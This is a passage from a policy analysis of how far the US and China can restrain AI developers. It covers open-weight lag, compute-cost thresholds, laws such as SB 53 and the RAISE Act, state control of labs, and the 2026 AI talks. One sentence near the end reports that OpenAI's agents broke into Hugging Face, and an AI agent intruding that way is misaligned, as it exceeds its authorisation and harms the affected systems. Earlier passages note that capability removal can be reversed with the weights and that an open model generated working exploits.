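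The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it erased only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so Moonshot still published a much better hacking tool than its last one. General coding skill probably accounts for much of what remained, and the company could not remove that without ruining the product. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skill back in, though this would take more work than removing the model's refusals.

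*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This principle lets open models become as dangerous as closed ones after a delay. It would be much stricter if the closed labs agreed to stop advancing, because Moonshot would then have to stay at or below their level. But the principle covers only hacking, Moonshot can abandon it, and other open developers do not have to follow it. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's own test, so a hacker could use that model instead.

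There is no public sign that Beijing told Moonshot to remove the data. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot must have started removing data before then, although it may have known what officials were planning.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. MacCarthy had written in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. The release, and the exemption for published technology in China's draft export controls, suggest that Beijing has not yet imposed that requirement, at least for models at K3.1 Pro's level. Beijing could almost certainly have stopped the release, since Moonshot announced the date twelve days in advance.

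### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to ten. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon published it on 1 December and has not signed the September accord.

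Epoch AI used a different index and found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking as of October. In tests earlier in the year, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train, intentionally or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

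Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the time Congress took to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. If legislators began work on a bill only after a closed lab released a dangerous model, an open model of similar ability would probably be available before they finished. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which is more realistic than using it to pass a law.

### What falling costs do to a size threshold

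Many proposed limits apply only above a certain size, so that governments can concentrate on a few big developers. But the size needed for any given ability keeps falling. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for OpenAI's o3 to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

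Suppose a government requires a licence for any AI job costing more than $10 million, because it thinks that a hacking campaign by AI agents on that scale would be dangerous. At a 13-fold annual fall, the cost of the same campaign would be:

After one year: $10,000,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $770,000

After two years: $10,000,000 ÷ 13<sup>2</sup> ≈ $59,000

After three years: $10,000,000 ÷ 13<sup>3</sup> ≈ $4,600

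The campaign would fall below the licensing threshold almost immediately, and after three years an individual could afford it. In practice, costs would fall less steadily. Roodman and Bye find that they fall about 75-fold a year when an ability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

These figures are for running a model, but most AI laws set their thresholds by training computation, for which estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Scher and colleagues assume threefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which comes from MIRI, as does their draft treaty, forecasts about twentyfold over the next year.

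At Epoch AI's rate of a tenfold fall each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 10<sup>24</sup> in two. A regulator could lower the threshold to match, but would then have many more developers to supervise.

### Who existing laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to follow a published safety framework. Developers with less revenue still have to publish a transparency report on each model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. But the act exempts universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a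 consortium that runs a shared supercomputer for New York's universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Law | Size threshold | University research | Open-weight publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | No general exemption | Same duties as closed developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Exempt | Same duties as closed developers |
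| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the strictest duties | Exempt if the model is solely for research | Exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | None; they apply to services for the public | Exempt unless it serves the public | Covered if they also run a public service in China |

The revenue threshold is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. A company like that could train a very large model and still be subject only to California's lighter duties. The federal bill from July would divide developers similarly. Under the text published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside bodies would assess the safety frameworks of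 "very large" frontier developers.

Startups that build on other companies' models mostly fall outside the American laws, which cover developers that train a frontier model. The European Commission's guidelines address these startups more directly. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, but most startups use far less.

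The EU can also apply its strictest duties to a model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations if it is capable enough, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. This flexibility should help as costs fall, but officials would first have to notice the smaller model. In the United States, the state laws may be struck down or overridden before they need updating. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both could be prime targets for a legal challenge, and President Trump wants federal law to override state rules on AI development.

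China's rules avoid the problem of a size threshold, because a public chatbot needs approval however small its model is. But they don't cover university research or publishing model weights for others to run.

### What universities and volunteers have trained

Public research groups have trained some fairly large models. Volunteer networks, which connect chips in many places over the internet, have trained smaller ones. The computation used to train a model is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data.

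| Model | Who trained it | Date | Parameters and tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | An international research group, on a French public supercomputer | July 2022 | 176 billion; 366 billion | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| INTELLECT-1 | The startup Prime Intellect and partners, on three continents | November 2024 | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Apertus | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion; 15 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
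| Covenant-72B | Participants in an open network, over the internet | March 2026 | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

Apertus used about a third of the computation that Belfield gives for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier. Apertus would have exceeded the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but it is far below California's threshold. Covenant-72B used about one two-hundredth of the computation set by that threshold. This was still about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used sixteen months earlier, so volunteer networks are growing quickly from a low base.

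Universities can do more by starting from someone else's model. Early in 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere took an open model from Alibaba and trained it further on 1,000 worked problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, and the resulting model, s1, beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. A limit on large training runs would not have covered this work, although it could have stopped Alibaba from training the original model.

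### Whether small developers matter

Belfield argues that small developers cannot afford frontier training. For 2030, Belfield projects a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or open-source group could raise that much, and probably no startup could either. None of the models in the table came close to the frontier of its day, which supports this argument.

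But Belfield's argument concerns who will build the most capable model next. A government that promises to keep an ability out of circulation also has to worry about everyone who could reach it later. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold a year, a group with the computation used to train Apertus could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 14 months. If it falls threefold a year, that would take two and a half years. Epoch AI's wider range of rates gives about eight months to four years.

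Small developers might not keep up that pace if the large labs stopped. Epoch AI thinks much of the fall in training computation comes from better data, including data generated by stronger models. In one early case, a developer used a larger model to train a smaller one, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and used 3 percent of the original computation. If no lab could build a stronger model, small developers would have nothing better to copy. They would probably approach the agreed limit quickly and then have trouble passing it. Some improvements also help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI cites experiments in which switching to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6 in a tiny run and by a factor of 26 in a run 30 times larger.

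Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because falling costs help the large labs too, and frontier models are getting both smarter and cheaper. This is a good argument about commercial competition, and it is somewhat reassuring about hacking, since defenders can use the better models. It is weaker when an attacker can do serious harm with an older model. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each.

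Small developers are unlikely to be the first to build something that the large labs have agreed not to build, but they are likely to spread what the labs have already built. A government could tolerate a few late imitators under an aggregate limit, which depends on the total across all developers. A weakest-link limit, which fails if any one developer breaks it, would have to cover small developers within a few years.

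Neither government has an obvious advantage with all three groups. Beijing could more easily stop the publication of weights, because a few Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, whereas an American ban might violate the First Amendment. But Xi Jinping has backed open weights, so Beijing would have to change its policy first. Both governments fund much of their countries' university research and could attach conditions to the money. Startups are harder to track, and the most practical way to find them is probably through the companies that rent them chips. That would catch a startup training a large model from scratch, but not one that needs only 16 chips for half an hour.

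## How American and Chinese analysts judge each other's control of AI firms

Even if a government could restrain every AI developer in its country, it would still have to convince the other government that it had done so. American officials often assume that Beijing can make Chinese companies do whatever it wants. Chinese commentators disagree about how much power Washington has over American companies. These beliefs became more important in 2026, when the two governments resumed official talks on AI after a gap of about two years.

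### The American case that Beijing commands its companies

In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, told technology executives in San Francisco that Chinese law forces companies and researchers to share technology with the military. Americans who take this view usually cite the 2017 National Intelligence Law and civil-military fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military development.

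American policymakers frequently cite China's National Intelligence Law and Data Security Law when they warn about Chinese technology companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026). Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers can complain to a higher office, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

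Lawyers disagree about how much the wording of Chinese law matters. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei sent American regulators a declaration by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, who argued that Chinese law does not let officials make Huawei install spying equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording matters little, because no Chinese court would stop the party's leaders from making such a demand. Jeremy Daum, in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024), thinks American critics have exaggerated what Article 7 of that law requires, but doubts that the state's power over companies depends on it. If Clarke and Daum are right, Beijing could not reassure Americans by amending the law.

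The law is also weak evidence that Beijing could make companies hold back AI development. It covers only help for intelligence agencies, which is usually a much smaller burden on a company than stopping AI training would be.

### Evidence of bargaining

Many scholars of Chinese politics describe a system in which officials and companies are less obedient. Lieberthal and Oksenberg (1988), in *Policy Making in China*, studied large energy projects and found that decisions came from long bargaining among ministries and provinces, few of which could give orders to the others. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), in *Beyond Ownership*, argue that the state controls the companies it owns less tightly than outsiders assume, while large private companies also depend on its favour. In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang describes how regulators left technology companies largely alone for years, then punished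 them too harshly, then eased off.

Ant Group's handling of its loan data is an example of uneven compliance. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Ant and Tencent were refusing to give their customers' loan records to a credit agency backed by the central bank, even though both companies owned shares in the agency. Two years later, after regulators stopped its share sale, Ant began sending such records to the central bank. More recently, the National Data Administration has tried to list the data that large companies hold, but early efforts reportedly met resistance, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

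Both camps can cite the Ant case as evidence. The company resisted while the request came from one regulator among several, and gave in once the leadership was plainly angry with it. Pompeo's claim is therefore closest to the truth on matters that top leaders care about and are paying attention to. But a limit on AI would have to last for years, including times when those leaders were busy with something else.

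### Who supplies the Chinese military with AI

Two studies of purchasing records from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggest that China's military uses companies well beyond the state arms industry. This is what we would expect if civil-military fusion put every firm at the military's disposal, but the studies do not show that the military can use every company.

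*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) identifies 343 contracts for AI equipment in public procurement records from 2020. The contracts went to 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded since 2010. Only 22 of the suppliers, or 8 percent, were under American export controls or sanctions.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used a larger sample of 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The winners were 1,560 different organisations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. About three quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and roughly two thirds of those companies dated from 2010 or later. State arms groups were still among the biggest winners, as were research institutions with old military ties.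 (Seven universities under the industry ministry have such close ties that they are known as the Seven Sons of National Defence.)

The military clearly buys a lot of AI from private companies, so military-civil fusion exists in practice. But Chinese officials counted more than 4,500 AI companies in 2024, so even if all 1,560 contract winners had been AI companies, about two thirds of the industry would have won no published contract. Nearly four fifths of the winners had won only one contract.

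These figures come from published notices, which leave out secret contracts that probably cover the most sensitive work, and a count of contracts does not show how important each one was. Most of the winners presumably wanted the money, so the notices also do not show whether the state could compel an unwilling company. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Kania and Laskai warn against assuming that China has already achieved fusion, and describe barriers that keep private companies out of military work.

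Evidence about government control of frontier labs is easy to misread. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records of the military and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military unit can use its models without asking the company. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have also built a tool on Meta's open model Llama, which isn't evidence that Beijing controls Meta. The procurement records show that the military is interested in DeepSeek's models, but not whether DeepSeek would obey a government order to stop making them.

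American frontier labs have more visible military ties than Chinese ones. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements of the same size as Anthropic's. A Chinese analyst who judged control only by published contracts might conclude that Washington has more control over its labs than Beijing has over its own.

### How fusion could make a promise less believable

Military-civil fusion probably makes it easier for Beijing to learn what companies are doing. The Asia Society describes "rapid response groups" that the military's science and technology commission set up in 2018. These groups watch for commercial breakthroughs and put the companies in touch with military users. They have been active in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, and seem to have kept working through recent purges of senior officers. A group that looks for useful technology is more likely than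 a party committee or a state-appointed director to understand what a lab has built. If Beijing promised to limit AI, it could use these groups to find companies breaking the limit.

The same groups would make Americans less willing to believe the promise. When a civilian lab stops a training run, its staff, chips and model could move to a military institute that no foreigner may visit. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is secretly continuing a forbidden project, and then sees its leading labs stop. If China is honest, assume the labs stop with probability 0.9. If the military has taken over the project, the labs can stop as well, say with probability 0.8. After seeing them stop, the analyst should put the chance of a secret project at:

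(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28

The analyst has learned almost nothing. If the military could not take over the work, a cheating government would need the labs themselves to carry on, and they might stop with a probability of only 0.2:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

These probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two results does not depend much on the exact numbers. The easier it is to move work between civilian and military bodies, the less an outsider can learn from a civilian pause. To make such a pause convincing, Beijing would have to let foreigners check military computing too, or agree to limits on chips that applied to everyone.

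Beijing has a similar reason to doubt an American pause. Since April 2024, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This is sensible safety work, but the Asia Society thinks such close cooperation can reinforce Beijing's belief that American labs are becoming part of the national-security state. Chinese researchers have argued that outsiders need access to a model to assess its safety. The Asia Society expects Washington to see this as an attempt to obtain American technology.

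### Chinese views of Washington's control

Chinese media commented at length on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Many writers enjoyed the dispute because Anthropic had banned Chinese-controlled companies from its services and had just accused three Chinese labs of copying its models. The commentators drew different conclusions about American power.

One outlet quoted by the Atlantic Council saw "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". According to ChinaTalk, The Paper, a Chinese state-affiliated news site, treated the Anthropic dispute as a fight between Silicon Valley and Washington, and noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The business site TMTPost predicted that their struggle for control of models would get worse.

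Other commentators thought that Anthropic's own arguments had worked against it. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and they reasoned that a government will insist on controlling AI if it is that dangerous. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests. A column on the news site Guancha was fairer to Amodei, arguing that he worries about powerful AI in anyone's hands, which is why he could both criticise Chinese labs and refuse the Pentagon.

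A harsher reading is that Washington can take what it wants. Alvarez (2026), in *The fight to control AI*, published by the state magazine Beijing Review, warned that the US government may force private AI companies to become extensions of state power, and contrasted this with China's "disciplined" position. Alvarez also reported that a judge had blocked the Pentagon's measures, which counts against the argument. Some commentators cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training as proof that the state always overrides company ethics. Anthropic said it had changed the policy because of its competitors, so that inference is weak.

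These readings have opposite implications for an American promise to limit AI.

| Chinese reading | Could Washington restrain its labs? | How Beijing would probably explain a breach by an American lab |
|---|---|---|
| American governance is in disorder | Not reliably, because companies resist and policy changes | Washington may have lost control |
| Labs are caught by their own security arguments | More and more, as AI becomes a security matter | Washington probably could have stopped it |
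| The state can commandeer companies | Yes, whenever it wants to | Washington ordered it or allowed it |

A Chinese official who believed American governance was in disorder would want proof that a limit was legally binding on the companies, while one who thought Washington could take control of its AI labs would worry instead about Washington's intentions.

It is hard to tell which view Chinese officials hold. State media have an obvious reason to make American policy look chaotic or menacing, and the Atlantic Council cautions that much of the commentary shows how Beijing wants Chinese readers to see the dispute. Commercial sites such as TMTPost can choose their arguments more freely, but they work under the same censors. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think China settled the question years ago, because nobody there ever pretended that an AI company could set limits on the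 military. This supports Pompeo's view of China, though those observers also have reason to praise their own system.

Chinese scholars have said less about Washington's control of its labs and more about the terms of cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several of their views from May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and preferred narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a channel for reporting incidents. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted to build on an earlier understanding about nuclear weapons. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would not let the United States bring it under rules that Washington had written alone. These scholars seem to worry more about who would write the rules than about whether American companies would obey them.

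### What the 2026 talks asked of companies

The two governments had held one official meeting on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The meetings did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced it, but the Asia Society notes that Washington issued no matching statement at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen weeks, on 20 September, when Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues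 on AI related issues* (2026).

A source told Reuters that, before that meeting, Washington wanted to ask American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI (The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*). The proposal treated Chinese labs as companies that could make their own decisions, which is not how American officials usually describe them. It would have relied on voluntary commitments, and it does not appear in what the two governments later announced.

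Around the same time, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published what observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks. The broadcaster wanted the two countries to separate real security threats from ordinary competition. It said the United States must first prove that its rules were "equally effective against its own companies", and suggested that Washington investigate Anthropic and require outside audits. Although this comes from state media, it is the clearest sign that Beijing wanted evidence of Washington's control over American labs before discussing limits on Chinese ones.

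The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States already mostly meets this condition. It notes that Washington had restricted American models, though it had exempted Chinese open-weight ones from its voluntary testing framework. It also cites state attorneys general's investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require outside audits from January 2028. The restrictions on American models support the argument, but the other evidence is weaker. State investigations are not federal policy, the audits were more than a year away, and Beijing could not read the testing framework because it was secret.

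The think tank also guesses that the Communist Party believes it has its own labs under control and is more afraid of a reckless American lab. It cites no Chinese source for this. But if the guess is right, Beijing has a strong interest in an American promise that Washington can enforce.

Xi called for AI to stay under human control when he met Trump at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, set side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House says "super intelligence" where China says AI. Neither statement mentions companies. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI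 crisis*, 2026).

On 26 September, a day after the White House published its statement, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said he would rather not work with China on AI because America was "leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). He likened warnings about AI to other fears he calls hoaxes. Three days later, he announced the voluntary accord with six American companies. The accord gives China no part in checking whether the companies comply.

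Trump said that he did not want to slow American labs down, not that he lacked the power to. Earlier in the month, Bessent had given a different reason for not pausing: "the Chinese won't pause". He too was talking about choice, in this case Beijing's. Both sides' doubts in 2026 therefore seem to have been mainly about voluntary defection. The two sides never got far enough for involuntary defection to become the main obstacle.

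Some Chinese commentators also doubted American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. MIRI is more hopeful about Beijing. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists official statements in favour of cooperation, including a speech in July in which Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Such statements are some evidence that Beijing is willing to cooperate, but it gives up little by making them, and they do not show that it would enforce a limit on its own labs.

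The incident channel may be the first part of these talks to depend on companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI knew far more about it than any government did. The US government can warn China quickly only if a lab alerts it first. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, which is far too slow for a crisis channel. No federal law requires anything similar.

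By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the next session of the dialogue to cover pre-release checks on advanced models, which would affect companies directly. China's public summary did not mention these checks.

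Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent describes an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work.

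This understanding concerns what armed forces do, so each government can comply by controlling its own officers, much as states could comply with the 1963 test ban. It does not require companies to limit what they build, release or sell. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a Chinese negotiator could read the understanding as a sign that Washington accepts limits on autonomous weapons if it sets them itself. But Bessent's wording may leave smaller operations to AI, and he also said American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

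Neither government is known to have asked its companies to restrain themselves as a result of the talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Experts without authority, and officials without expertise

The Asia Society, an American non-profit, thinks that even leaders who wanted an AI agreement would have trouble carrying it out. It argues that the United States and China both have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who can give orders about advanced models do not know enough to judge them, and the people who understand the models best have no such authority.

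In the United States, the most knowledgeable body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by voluntary agreement with the labs and can't block a release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

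Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the lead on examining new models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role. The lead agencies know a lot about hacking, but less about dangers such as biological weapons or a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The Treasury's role is especially awkward because Bessent leads the talks with China with a small staff, and his department has little tradition of AI work.

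China divides the work among even more bodies. The Cyberspace Administration approves public chatbots, the industry ministry writes technical standards, and the state planning agency deals with investment and data centres. The police, intelligence service and military also have their own interests. None of these bodies specialises in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and institutes. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not and cannot give orders to companies.

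The Chinese officials whom Americans meet may also lack power over the rest of the state. The foreign ministry has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the agencies that deal with AI companies. The commerce ministry has more influence through export controls, but the planning agency can overrule it in sensitive cases. He Lifeng is a senior leader, but he handles finance and trade. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the Cyberspace Administration, and Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology. The Asia Society thinks Xi has deliberately spread responsibility for AI among several leaders, so a promise from one might not bind the others.

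If so, Bessent and He are in a similar position. Both are economic officials, and neither runs the bodies that test or regulate AI models in his country. They could agree on a sentence about dangerous models and then find that nobody at home was responsible for deciding which models were dangerous. The Asia Society says this is what went wrong after Geneva, when diplomats and White House staff set up a channel but no agency with technical knowledge and authority took over the work.

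The argument is persuasive about routine cooperation, but the Asia Society may overstate how much the gap would hinder an emergency order. Officials with authority can act without much expertise, as the June order against Anthropic and the Manus case showed. But without expertise they are more likely to make mistakes, and a foreign government would have trouble predicting whether they would judge the next model the same way.

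The expertise a government needs also depends on what it promises. Inspectors can count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use without knowing what a model can do, so a limit on the size of training runs would need fewer specialists. A ban on models that can design a biological weapon would need people who could test for that ability, and an official who would act on their results even if the company objected. The Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear misuse may still be among the easier subjects for technical talks, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to have such models.
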